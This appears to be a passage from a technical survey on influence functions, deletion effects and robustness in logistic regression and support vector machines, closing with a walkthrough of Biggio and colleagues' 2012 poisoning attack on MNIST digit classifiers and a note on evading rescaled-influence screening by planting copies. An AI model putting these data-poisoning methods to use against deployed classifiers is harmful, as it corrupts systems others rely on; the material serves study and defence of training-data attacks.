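Koh and Liang's 2017 test became the model for later ones. They trained a logistic regression with a squared penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and estimated how deleting individual training points would change a test loss. They then retrained without each point and found that the actual changes closely matched the estimates. The stochastic method was also accurate, although it did not use every training point. A setting that needed less computation gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential points.

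They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of MNIST. Training had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and H had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term (a multiple of the identity matrix) to make it invertible. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues reported in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 for logistic regression, but only 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron, a network with layers of non-linear units.

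They attribute the contrast to strong convexity. The penalised logistic objective curves upwards in every direction, so retraining reaches the same minimum from any starting point. A network's objective can have many minima, so retraining from scratch may end far from the original weights for reasons unrelated to the deleted point. The influence function is a derivative at the original weights, so it can't capture such a change.

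Bae and colleagues divide the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts: retraining from scratch, damping, stopping training before the minimum, the linear approximation, and the approximate solution of the linear system. Stopping early matters because a network that is still improving would change with further training even if no point were deleted. In the neural networks they tested, most of the mismatch came from the first three parts. All five parts were small for logistic regression on two medical data sets.

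They then compared the network estimates with a different target, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It removes the deleted point's loss but penalises changes in the weights and in the predictions on the training data, so the network stays close to the original. For the perceptron, the estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with this target. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate this target rather than the effect of retraining. Such estimates may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, but they are of little use to an auditor who needs to know what a retrained network would predict.

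Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 is hard to reconcile with Bae and colleagues' results. For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues found correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 when they retrained from scratch, and between −0.28 and 0.51 when they continued from the trained weights. They deleted only 20 points per network, so each correlation is imprecise, but all are well below 0.86.

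The correlation of 0.999 for logistic regression does not establish that the influence estimates are the right size. Correlation measures whether the estimates are proportional to the actual changes, so estimates half the right size would have the same correlation.

### Deleting a group of points

For a group T, the influence estimate is the sum of the members' estimates, H⁻¹ Σ ∇loss_i over T. Every term uses the Hessian of the full data, even though deleting the group removes its members' curvature from H. Removing one point among thousands barely changes H, but a coherent group may supply most of the curvature in some direction. Each member's estimated influence is then small because the other members still constrain the fit in that direction.

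In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the influence approximation fail. They trained penalised binary or multiclass logistic regressions on five data sets.

| Data set | Task | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
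| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognise ten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Find chemicals that cause diseases, from text | 24,177 | 328 |

For each data set they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training points. Some groups were made up of points that shared a feature value or formed a cluster, some of points that all helped or all harmed the same test prediction, and some of random points, for comparison. They then retrained the model without each group and measured the change in a test prediction, in a test loss and in the loss on the deleted points.

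The estimates often had large errors, but they ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, and it rose with λ. The estimates were consistently too small, except for groups whose deletion was expected to lower the test loss.

The convexity of the test loss can explain that exception. The influence estimate assumes the loss keeps the slope it has at the current weights, but the loss flattens out as it falls towards zero. The estimate therefore overstates how much the loss falls for a given change in the weights. This counteracts the error from underestimating how far the weights move.

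Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups. In the CDR data, each group held the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and the estimates ranked the rules' effects on total test loss perfectly. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. Part of the reason is that each rule gives only one of the two labels, so deleting all the examples from a rule that labelled many shifts the balance between the classes. In MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they grouped the examples by the crowdworker who wrote them, and the rank correlation was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86.

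They note that the bias reverses when a group is added. New points add curvature to the training loss, which limits how far they can move the model, and the estimate omits this added curvature. Summed influences therefore tend to overstate the harm from a group of planted points.

### One Newton step

A better estimate uses the Hessian of the data that remain. At the trained weights the gradient of the full objective is zero, so the gradient of the objective without T is −Σ ∇loss_i over T. Approximate that objective near w by a quadratic with the curvature H₋T, the Hessian without the group's terms. For a move Δ, its gradient is −Σ ∇loss_i + H₋TΔ, and setting this to zero gives

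Δ = H₋T⁻¹ Σ ∇loss_i over T.

This is one step of Newton's method, which repeats the same calculation until it reaches the minimum. With the squared loss, a single step is exact because the objective is quadratic. In logistic regression, the step leaves out only the change in curvature as the weights move.

For a single point, H₋ᵢ differs from H by the rank-one matrix loss''_i x_i x_iᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

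Δ = H⁻¹∇loss_i/(1 − h_i), with h_i = q_i(1 − q_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i.

This is the ridge correction, except that the leverage also depends on the model's confidence. An unusual input has little leverage if its predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, even if the prediction is wrong, because q_i(1 − q_i) is then close to zero.

Adding up these one-point Newton steps gives another estimate for groups. Each step accounts for the curvature of its own point but not that of the other points in the group. The table compares all the estimates on the earlier example. The trained weight in that example is 0, so each entry is both the predicted change and the predicted new weight.

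| Deleted points | Influence | Sum of one-point Newton steps | Newton step for the group | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Second and third | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First and second | −0.33 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −0.52 |

Koh and colleagues found that the Newton step came very close to retraining in most of their settings, even where the influence estimate was far off. They also proved that the Newton step's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/(σ + λ)³ as λ grows, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of H that comes from the losses. The drawback is the extra computation, since every new group needs a new Hessian inverse.

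They could explain the underestimation only in special cases. If the group consists of k copies of one point, its Newton step is the summed influence divided by 1 − k h_i, so the sum always underestimates the Newton step. This rule does not hold for groups of different points, and on synthetic data they constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. Why the estimates work so much better on real data sets remained an open question.

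### As many features as points

The leverages of all n points add up to p − λ tr(H⁻¹), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This total can't exceed p, or n, because each leverage is below 1. The Diabetes data has 127 features and 20,000 points, so the average leverage is below 0.007 and the correction hardly matters for a typical point. Dogfish has more features than points, so nearly every image may be the only one to cover some direction, and little besides the penalty keeps the average leverage from approaching 1. If it does approach 1, the influence estimate is too small for ordinary points as well as for outliers.

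Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Newfluence* that, for large n and p with a fixed ratio between them, the influence estimate of the change in a test loss equals the actual change times 1 − h_i, up to an error that becomes negligible as n grows. They assume Gaussian features, a smooth convex loss and a smooth, strongly convex penalty. More data don't remove the bias if the number of features grows in proportion.

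Their own estimate, Newfluence, takes the one-point Newton step and then evaluates the test loss at the new weights. The influence function instead estimates the change in test loss from its slope at the original weights. For the third point of the example, applying the slope to the Newton step gives an estimated fall of 0.33 in the test loss. Evaluating the loss at the new weights gives 0.28, which is closer to the actual fall of 0.29.

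Zou and colleagues compared Newfluence with the influence function on simulated data with twice as many features as points. For each of 100 test points, they ranked the training points by estimated and by actual influence and measured the agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders. With λ = 0.01, τ was between 0.99 and 1.00 for Newfluence and 0.88 for the influence function, so the influence function put about 94 per cent of pairs in the right order. With λ = 10, both methods ranked the points perfectly.

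Zou and colleagues report a total leverage that gives an average of 0.69 per point at λ = 0.01. The influence estimates were therefore, on average, less than a third of the correct size, but they still ranked the points fairly well. Zou and colleagues warn that a highly influential point may look harmless because 1 − h_i differs between points. Their simulation is a mild test of this, since Gaussian inputs with many features all have nearly the same length, and the leverages differ mainly because the predicted probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 for some points than for others.

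In July 2026, *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* examined how the actual deletion effects are distributed over a training set. It measures each effect as the squared length of the change in the weights, again for Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio of points to features. As the numbers of points and features grow, the distribution approaches a fixed shape that can be computed from a set of equations. For logistic regression, most points have a low or moderate effect, and a small fraction have a high one. A simulation with 4,000 features and 8,000 points agreed well with the prediction.

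In the proof, the change in the weights is approximately loss'_i H₋ᵢ⁻¹x_i. For Gaussian inputs with many features, the length of H₋ᵢ⁻¹x_i is almost the same for every point, so the size of the change depends almost entirely on |loss'_i|, which in logistic regression is q_i. Sorting the points by training loss, or by the size of their coefficients, would therefore put them in nearly the correct order of influence. The same procedure put the most influential point last in the ridge example because that point, at (30, 0), had a more unusual input than any in the Gaussian data.

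On average, a point has less effect the farther it lies from the decision boundary of the model trained without it. At any given distance, the points split into a large group with little effect and a small group with a strong effect, and points that the model misclassifies have more effect than points it classifies correctly. Experiments on digits and chest X-rays, which measured how adding an artificial point changed test error, gave qualitatively similar results. However, the proof assumes that labels are a fixed function of the input. A wrong label breaks this assumption, and the extension to noisy labels is only a conjecture.

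*Influence Diagnostics* leaves open how to estimate the influence of a group of points, because the correlations within a group are hard to handle. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) assume that these correlations are weak and estimate a group's effect by summing the one-point Newton steps from the table above. This takes little more computation than the influence function. Because the estimate is additive, the group of k points with the largest estimated effect on a prediction consists of the k points with the largest individual estimates.

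Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the rescaled estimates with logistic regression on five data sets of images, emails and sounds, deleting between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the points. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the results of retraining, while the influence estimates were typically too small. On Dogfish, the two estimates agreed only when the penalty was strong. On film reviews with 512 features, they agreed when there were many reviews, but the influence estimates worsened first as the researchers reduced the sample. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sounds and on the smallest samples of reviews.

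Rubinstein and Hopkins also show that influence functions do not always rank groups well. They attribute good rankings to similar correction factors. If 1/(1 − h_i) is about the same for most points, the influence estimates are all too small by about the same factor and stay in order. When they classified cats and dogs, the groups chosen by different methods had different factors, and the influence function ranked them wrongly. High rank correlations on other data therefore do not guarantee good rankings on a new data set, especially when comparing groups of different kinds.

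The theorem behind the rescaled estimate bounds the distance to the group's Newton step, which is a weaker guarantee than Newfluence's bound on the distance to the retrained model, but it covers groups and does not require Gaussian data. The bound grows with the square of the group's size and with the overlap between different points' gradients and curvatures. In an informal calculation for least squares with Gaussian inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the rescaled estimate is reliable for groups much smaller than n/√p. For their cat and dog images, n/√p is about 212, but they deleted groups of up to 480 points, well beyond the range this calculation supports.

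They also tested the estimate on poisoned data by adding test images of cars and trucks to the training set, one at a time and with the wrong label. For each image, they estimated how deleting it would change the model's prediction for that image. The influence function tended to understate the change, while the rescaled estimate was much closer. A defender who used the rescaled estimate to screen for influential points would therefore be less likely to miss such an image.

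An attacker could get around this correction by planting copies of a point. Suppose ten identical points each have a leverage of 0.05 and an individual influence of g. Their summed influence is 10g, which rescaling raises only to 10g/0.95, or about 10.5g, but the Newton step for the whole group is 10g/(1 − 0.5) = 20g. Correcting the points one at a time misses this difference because each copy masks the effect of the others. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence.

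## Support vector machines: influence under the hinge loss

In ridge and logistic regression, the curvature of the losses limits how far the weights move when a training point is removed. The hinge loss is two straight lines joined at a kink, so it has no curvature except there. In a support vector machine, the points exactly at the kink, called margin points, limit the movement instead. When another point changes, the coefficients of the margin points readjust, which can keep the weights from moving at all.

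### A four-point example

This example uses an SVM with one feature, no intercept and C = 1. A point's margin is the weight w times y·x, so only the product y·x matters. The four training points have products of 4, 2, 0.4 and −0.2, and any positive w misclassifies the last one.

The trained weight is 0.5, which gives margins of 2, 1, 0.2 and −0.1. The points at 0.4 and −0.2 are error points with α = 1, and together they contribute 0.2 to the weight. The reserve point at 4 contributes nothing. The margin point at 2 must supply the remaining 0.3, so its α is 0.15.

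| Point (y·x) | Set | α | Term in the weight | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reserve | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Margin | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Error | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | Error | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

Deleting only the point at 0.4 raises the margin point's α from 0.15 to 0.35, and deleting only the point at −0.2 lowers it from 0.15 to 0.05. Deleting both error points raises it to 0.25. The weight stays at 0.5 in all three cases.

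Deleting the margin point removes this adjustment. The two error points alone would give a weight of 0.2, but the point at 4 would then have a margin of only 0.8, so it could not remain a reserve point. The new minimum is at a weight of 0.25, where that point's margin is exactly 1 and its α is 0.0125.

The coefficients therefore don't rank the points by influence. The two largest belong to points whose deletion has no effect, while the margin point, the only one whose deletion has an effect, has an α of 0.15. Sorting by training loss fails as well, because the margin point's loss is zero.

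Deleting any reserve point leaves the weights unchanged. Its α is 0, so it does not appear in the stationarity condition, which the old weights still satisfy after the deletion. Deleting an error point changes the weights unless the margin points can compensate for it completely.

### While the three sets stay fixed

How far the margin points can compensate follows from the training problem in terms of the α_i, known as the dual problem. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write it as

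minimise ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j Q_ij − Σ α_i, subject to Σ α_i y_i = 0 and 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C,

where Q_ij = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) and K is the inner product or another kernel. The kinks have disappeared from the objective, which is quadratic, and have become the limits 0 and C. Reserve and error points sit at those limits. Only the margin points can respond to a small change elsewhere, and they do so linearly.

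With an intercept b, the margin of point i is Σ_j Q_ij α_j + y_i b. Let S be the set of margin points and change some other point c slightly. If every point stays in its set, the margins in S must remain equal to 1 and the α_i y_i must still sum to zero. This gives

Σ_{j in S} Q_ij Δα_j + y_i Δb = −Δ(Q_ic α_c) for each i in S,

Σ_{j in S} y_j Δα_j = −y_c Δα_c.

There is one equation for each margin point and one for the intercept, which matches the number of unknowns. Biggio and colleagues use this system in their 2012 attack to predict how the model responds when they move a planted point. The planted point's α_c stays fixed while its kernel values with the margin points change. Collect those changes in a vector ΔQ_Sc, let Q_SS hold the entries of Q among margin points, and define v = Q_SS⁻¹y_S and ζ = y_S·v. The solution is

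Δb = −α_c (v·ΔQ_Sc)/ζ,

Δα_S = −α_c Q_SS⁻¹ΔQ_Sc − vΔb.

The Δb term in Δα_S restores the balance between the classes. If the model has no intercept, this term and the last equation of the system drop out.

Deleting a point leaves its input unchanged and reduces α_c to zero. In the four-point example, Q_SS is 2 × 2 = 4, and for the point at 0.4, Q_ic is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Deleting that point lowers its α by 1, which raises the margin point's α by 0.8/4 = 0.2, from 0.15 to 0.35. Retraining gives the same result.

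A linear model without an intercept allows a geometric reading of the same result. Because every margin point keeps its margin, the change in w must be perpendicular to every margin point's input. Let P be the projection onto the space that those inputs span, so that (I − P)x_c is the part of x_c that no combination of them can reproduce. Deleting error point c then changes the weights by

w₋c − w = −C y_c (I − P)x_c.

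*Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (2018) uses this projection to estimate the prediction for a held-out error point. If there are as many linearly independent margin points as features, P is the identity and the margin points determine w. The four-point example is such a case, with one feature and one margin point. With an intercept, it takes one more margin point to determine the model.

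The formula is exact for a whole deletion, however large, provided that no point moves from one set to another during the deletion. Researchers often assume this condition holds. For example, *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* (2018) analyses leave-one-out models assuming that the margin points and the error points stay the same.

### When a point changes set

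Deleting the margin point in the example breaks this assumption. We can trace the effect by gradually lowering the weight ω on the point's loss from 1 to 0, as for ridge regression. Lee (2020), in *Assessment of Case Influence in Support Vector Machine*, calls ω the case weight. With this weight, the upper limit on the point's α becomes ωC.

As ω falls from 1 to 0.15, the solution does not change, because the point's α is only 0.15. Below 0.15 the limit binds and the point becomes an error point with α = ω. No margin point is left to compensate, so the trained weight falls as 0.2 + 2ω. At ω = 0.025 the weight is 0.25 and the reserve point reaches the margin. As ω falls from there to 0, the new margin point's α rises to offset the first point's shrinking contribution, and the weight stays at 0.25.

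The path is flat, then steep, then flat again. Lee shows that the coefficients and the scores always follow such a piecewise linear path, with a breakpoint wherever a point changes set. To compute it, solve the linear system for the current sets and find how far ω can fall before one of the following happens:

- a margin point's α reaches 0, making it a reserve point;
- a margin point's α reaches its upper limit, making it an error point;
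- a reserve or error point's margin reaches 1, making it a margin point.

The algorithm then moves the affected point to its new set, solves the system again and continues. At ω = 0, this gives exactly the model that retraining would give.

Incremental training, which Biggio and colleagues credit to Cauwenberghs and Poggio (2001), works the same way. To add a point, it raises the point's α from 0, adjusting the other α values so that the solution stays optimal, until the point reaches the margin or its α reaches C. To remove a point, it runs the process backwards. Biggio and colleagues use it after each small move of their planted point, since the linear system does not directly give the size of move that would leave all three sets intact.

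*Multi-parametric Solution-path Algorithm for Instance-weighted Support Vector Machines* (2010) extends path following to changes in the weights of many points together. In an experiment on artificial data with an RBF kernel, C stayed at 10 for one group of points and rose from 0 to 10 for the rest. Computing the path was one to two orders of magnitude faster than SMO, a standard algorithm for training support vector machines, and the advantage grew with the number of training points. The same approach can delete a group of points exactly by lowering all their weights to zero together.

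The penalty can also produce such paths. *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025) computes leave-one-out errors for the lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty. The kinks are in the penalty, and the breakpoints occur where a feature enters or leaves the model. The algorithm updates a matrix factorisation at each breakpoint instead of starting again.

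The influence function is the slope of the path at ω = 1. Lee points out that this slope is zero for every point with a margin of at least 1, including the margin points. Lee also states that the slope is non-zero for points with a margin below 1, but this is false when the margin points fix all the weights. In the four-point example, the slope is zero for every point, so an exact influence function predicts that no deletion has any effect, but deleting the margin point halves the weight.

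Lee's alternative, a global measure, averages the change in the training losses over all values of ω, so it picks up effects that begin only after ω has fallen. It can still rank a margin point too low, because the path stays flat until ω reaches α_i/C. In the example, the change in the trained weight averages 0.02 over the path but is 0.25 at the end. The change at the end of the path is a better measure of the effect of deletion.

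### Smoothing the kink

If one ignores the kink, the losses add nothing to the Hessian H, so H = λI. The influence formula then estimates the effect of deleting an error point as −C y_c x_c, which is the point's entire term with the sign reversed. This estimate assumes that no other point's term changes.

The fixed-set formula replaces x_c with (I − P)x_c, and a projection never makes a vector longer. The plain Hessian therefore overestimates how fast the weights move for an error point, unless x_c is perpendicular to every margin point's input. The overestimate grows as the margin points' inputs span more directions.

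Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They set the derivatives at the hinge loss's kink to zero, and the resulting influence estimates were inaccurate and too large. They explain that the second derivative carries no information about how close a point is to the kink.

Their remedy was to keep the trained weights but compute the influence with a smooth approximation to the hinge loss,

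t log(1 + exp((1 − m)/t)),

where m is the point's margin and t > 0 sets the width of the rounded corner. As t shrinks, this approaches the hinge loss. Its second derivative with respect to the score is 1/(4t) at m = 1 and dies away within a few multiples of t on either side. In the Hessian, points near the kink therefore have large curvature and the others almost none. As t approaches 0, H⁻¹ suppresses movement in the directions of the margin points, just as the projection does.

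Estimates computed with the smoothed loss had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes from retraining on the true hinge loss, and they remained accurate over a wide range of t. This shows that a smoothed loss can be used to predict how a model trained on the non-smooth hinge loss will change.

The table shows both estimates for the four-point example, with t = 0.1 for the smoothed loss. At the trained weight, the smoothed Hessian is about 11, of which the margin point contributes 10, while the plain Hessian is 1.

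| Deleted point (y·x) | Plain Hessian | Smoothed hinge | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.04 | 0 |
| −0.2 | +0.20 | +0.02 | 0 |

The plain Hessian wrongly assigns effects to two points and misses the effect of the margin point. Smoothing ranks the margin point first and shrinks the false effects, but its estimate for that point is well short of the true change. With t = 0.01, all the smoothed estimates are about a tenth as large and in the same order. Their size therefore depends on t, which has nothing to do with the data, and a correlation coefficient would not reveal this.

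Following the exact path avoids the choice of t and handles every change of set, but it requires a separate path for each deleted point. Smoothing requires solving only one linear system for each test point. A sensible approach is to use the smoothed estimates to pick out candidates and the path to measure their effects, as long as the sizes of the smoothed estimates aren't taken literally.

### A limit on the effect of one deletion

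Without following a path or retraining, one can bound how far deleting a point moves the weights. The earlier bound for convex losses, the norm of the deleted point's term, is α_i‖x_i‖ here, which is at most C‖x_i‖. One can prove this bound directly from the α_i, without needing a derivative at the kink.

Leave out the intercept for now. Let w′, α′_j and m′_j be the weights, coefficients and margins after deleting point i, with α′_i = 0, and let Δw = w′ − w. Both models are sums of inputs, so

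Δw = Σ_j (α′_j − α_j) y_j x_j.

Taking the inner product of both sides with Δw gives

‖Δw‖² = Σ_j (α′_j − α_j)(m′_j − m_j).

For each remaining point, the product on the right is zero or negative. Suppose the point's margin rises. If it was below 1, then α_j was already at its maximum C and cannot have increased. If it was 1 or more, then it is now above 1 and α′_j is 0, so again α_j cannot have increased. The same reasoning in reverse covers a falling margin. Only the deleted point's own product can be positive, which leaves

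‖Δw‖² ≤ −α_i(m′_i − m_i) = −α_i y_i x_i·Δw ≤ α_i‖x_i‖ ‖Δw‖.

Dividing by ‖Δw‖ gives ‖Δw‖ ≤ α_i‖x_i‖ ≤ C‖x_i‖.

In the four-point example, C‖x_i‖ is 4, 2, 0.4 and 0.2, and the tighter limits α_i‖x_i‖ are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Deleting each point actually changes the weight by 0, 0.25, 0 and 0. The limit is close for the margin point but very loose for the error points, because it leaves out the readjustment that cancels their effect. No smaller limit would hold for every data set. For example, if the only training point has a product of 0.5, the weight is 0.5 with α = 1, and deleting the point lowers the weight to 0, a change equal to the limit.

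Adding a point is the reverse of deleting one, so a planted point also moves the weights by at most C times its length. Flipping a label is equivalent to deleting the point and adding it back with the opposite label, so it moves the weights by at most 2C‖x_i‖. Planting k points moves the weights by at most C times the sum of their lengths.

The inequality also says something about the deleted point's own prediction. Since ‖Δw‖² cannot be negative, the margin of a point with α_i > 0 never rises when the point leaves the training set. Lee states the corresponding result for the whole path. Since Δw is no longer than α_i‖x_i‖, the margin can't fall by more than α_i‖x_i‖² either, and so

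m_i − α_i‖x_i‖² ≤ m′_i ≤ m_i.

For the four points, the lower bounds on the held-out margin are 2, 0.4, 0.04 and −0.14. The first three are positive, so the model trained without each of those points must classify it correctly. The point at −0.2 has an upper bound of −0.1, so the model trained without it must misclassify it. The leave-one-out error is therefore one in four, and finding it required training only one model. If a point's lower and upper bounds have different signs, they do not determine whether it is classified correctly. *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* (2015) uses bounds on the held-out margin in the same way for linear classifiers with a squared penalty.

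With an intercept, the deleted point's contribution to the inequality becomes −α_i y_i(x_i·Δw + Δb), so we need to control Δb to get a limit. If a margin point x_m stays on the margin, its score doesn't change, so Δb = −x_m·Δw and the limit becomes α_i‖x_i − x_m‖. Because the intercept lets the classifier shift freely, the limit depends on the deleted point's distance from another data point rather than from the origin.

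### Bounded kernels and unbounded inputs

With a kernel K, an input x_i has length √K(x_i, x_i) in the transformed space. For the RBF kernel this length is always 1, so deleting or adding a point changes the score at any input by at most C, wherever the point lies. For the ordinary inner product the length is ‖x_i‖, which has no upper limit.

The robustness results in statistics turn on this distinction. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, study models that minimise an average loss plus λ′ times the squared norm. They prove that adding one point to a sample of any size n changes the fitted function by at most a constant divided by n. The conditions are:

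- the loss is convex and depends only on the difference between label and prediction;
- the slope of the loss is bounded, which rules out the squared loss when labels have no limit;
- the kernel is continuous and bounded;
- λ′ is fixed and positive.

For a loss with slope at most 1, their limit equals 4C times the greatest input length, which is four times the limit above. Part of the gap comes from averaging, because adding a point also reduces the weight of every other point.

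Christmann and Steinwart need a second derivative of the loss to show that the influence function exists, but not for this result. As in ridge and logistic regression, their formula for the influence function multiplies the slope of the loss by the inverse Hessian applied to the input. With a bounded kernel, the influence of a single point is therefore bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is.

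Their regression theorem does not cover the hinge loss, but the C‖x_i‖ limit applies to it directly. Their earlier paper on classification, *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (2004), also treats support vector machines as a special case. In *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, Hable and Christmann (2009) prove a broader property for a class of losses that includes the hinge loss. Small errors in many points, or large errors in a small fraction of them, only slightly change the distribution of the trained model, whatever the sample size. They again assume a continuous convex loss with bounded slope, a bounded continuous kernel and a fixed λ′. They note that polynomial kernels, which include the ordinary inner product, are bounded only if the inputs are.

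The weights of a support vector machine stay bounded even if an input is unbounded. At w = 0 every hinge loss is 1, so the minimum of J is at most n, and ‖w‖ is therefore at most √(2nC). But a distant point can still determine the direction of w, no matter how many clean points there are.

If the four-point data set contains 1,000 copies of each point and the penalty relative to the average loss is unchanged, then λ = 1,000, C = 0.001, and the trained weight is still 0.5. An attacker then adds one point with y·x = −10,000. A positive weight would give this point an enormous loss, and the new minimum is at w = −0.0001, where the point's margin is exactly 1. The weight is tiny, but its sign has changed, so adding one point to 4,000 has reversed every prediction.

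If no input could be longer than 4, one planted point would move the weight by at most 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. The outlier filters discussed later impose such a limit by rejecting inputs too far from the others.

Christmann and Steinwart show the same weakness in a regression on 101 points, with inputs between −5 and 5 and labels that follow the line y = x plus noise. They used a loss that ignores residuals up to 0.1 and grows linearly beyond that. Moving the label at x = −2 to 100 had much less effect on this model than on one with the squared loss. They then added one, two or three copies of the point (100, 0), which had a large effect on the linear model but left predictions with an RBF kernel stable. The loss's bounded slope protects against extreme labels but not extreme inputs, so that protection has to come from the kernel.

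With a bounded kernel, predictions can still be sensitive to single points in regions with little data. A point far from the rest has no neighbours to offset its effect, and Christmann and Steinwart warn that adding one such point can change the predictions around it a lot if the model is flexible enough. Koh and Liang's images of dogs and fish show how local influence is in a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. Training images far from the test fish in pixel space had almost no influence on its prediction. Among nearby images, those of fish mostly helped the prediction and those of dogs mostly harmed it.

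The requirement of a fixed λ′ also matters in practice. Hable and Christmann show that robustness fails, under very mild conditions, if λ′ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Proofs that a support vector machine eventually learns the best possible classifier typically let λ′ shrink in this way. λ′ also shrinks if C is kept fixed while more data are collected, because λ′ is proportional to 1/(nC). With C fixed, the limit for a single point stays the same as n grows, but the combined limit for an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the points grows in proportion to n.

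## Poisoning a digit classifier with one training image

One planted point can move the weights of a support vector machine by at most C times the point's length. Within that limit, the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues searches for a damaging position for the point. The attacker copies a training image, gives the copy the wrong label, and then, keeping that label fixed, alters the pixels in small steps so that the retrained classifier does worse. The attacker measures progress by the hinge loss on a separate validation set, because the number of errors changes in jumps and so has no slope to follow.

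### The two parts of the gradient

Let c be the planted point and k a validation point. The margin of k is Σ_j Q_kj α_j + y_k b, where the sum runs over the training points, including c. A small move of x_c changes this margin by

α_c ΔQ_kc + (Σ_{j in S} Q_kj Δα_j + y_k Δb).

The first term is the direct effect of moving x_c, which changes the planted point's own contribution to the score of k. The bracket is the response of the rest of the model. The coefficients of the margin points and the intercept adjust to keep those points at a margin of exactly 1, and the linear system for fixed sets gives the size of each adjustment. The validation loss rises by the total fall in margin over the validation points whose margin is below 1.

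For a linear model without an intercept, the two parts combine into

Δw = α_c y_c (I − P) Δx_c,

where P is again the projection onto the space that the margin points' inputs span. The direct effect is α_c y_c Δx_c, and the response removes whatever part of it the margin points can reproduce.

The response can cancel the direct effect completely. In the earlier four-point example, the products y·x are 4, 2, 0.4 and −0.2, C is 1 and the trained weight is 0.5. Suppose an attacker adds a mislabelled fifth point and moves it away from the origin.

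| Product y·x of the planted point | Trained weight | Point with a margin of exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −1.7 | 0.5 | The point at 2 |
| −1.7 to −1.95 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | None |
| −1.95 to −5.95 | 0.25 | The point at 4 |
| −5.95 to −6.36 | Falls from 0.25 to −0.16 | None |
| Beyond −6.36 | Negative, approaching 0 | The planted point |

If the attacker copies the point at 2 or the point at 4 and flips its label, the copy starts at −2 or −4. Flipping the label halves the weight, but moving the copy slightly from there doesn't change the weight further. The gradient is therefore zero and the search stops immediately, although moving the point past −6.2 would reverse every prediction. With one feature, a single margin point is enough to determine the weight. A digit image has 784 pixels, and 100 training images span at most 100 of those 784 dimensions, so an attacker has far more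 directions in which to change an image.

The gradient also vanishes if the planted point becomes a reserve point, because the direct effect and the response are both proportional to α_c, which is then zero. Small moves of the point no longer change the model, so the attacker can't tell which way to move it. This can happen when the planted point lies too close to the region where its label would be correct. Starting from a copy of an image from the other class avoids this, because the copy begins well on the wrong side of the decision boundary for its label.

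The gradient is valid only while every point stays in its set, so Biggio and colleagues take small steps of constant length. The attack ends when a step raises the validation loss by less than a small threshold.

With the linear kernel, the attack also needs a limit on the inputs. The change in x_i·x_c depends on the direction x_c moves, not on its position, so the gradient stays the same until some point changes set, and nothing keeps the planted point near the data. Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface as unbounded and stop the attack when the point strays too far from the training data. Without a limit, the experiment would show little, because a sufficiently distant point can reverse a linear classifier trained on thousands of others. With the RBF kernel, the gradient approaches zero far from the data, so the search can converge to a peak without a limit.

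"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested a linear and an RBF kernel on artificial data with two features and 25 training points per class. With the linear kernel, the planted point was confined to a square and moved to a corner. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to give the highest classification error in the mapped area.

### The digit experiment

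Biggio and colleagues then attacked linear support vector machines that each tell two handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). The images came from MNIST, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. They trained on 100 images with C = 1, used 500 validation images to guide the attack, and measured the damage on the MNIST test images.

In the runs shown, one planted image raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The error at the first step of each run reflects only the flipped label. The final error was much higher, so most of the increase came from altering the image. The bottom of the 7 visibly straightens until it resembles a 1, the lower part of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8, and the 4 gains a ring of noise that makes it look more like a 0.

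These example runs show that such damage is possible, but not how often it occurs. Biggio and colleagues also planted several images one after another and averaged the results over many random training sets. The error grew steadily with the share of planted images but varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets.

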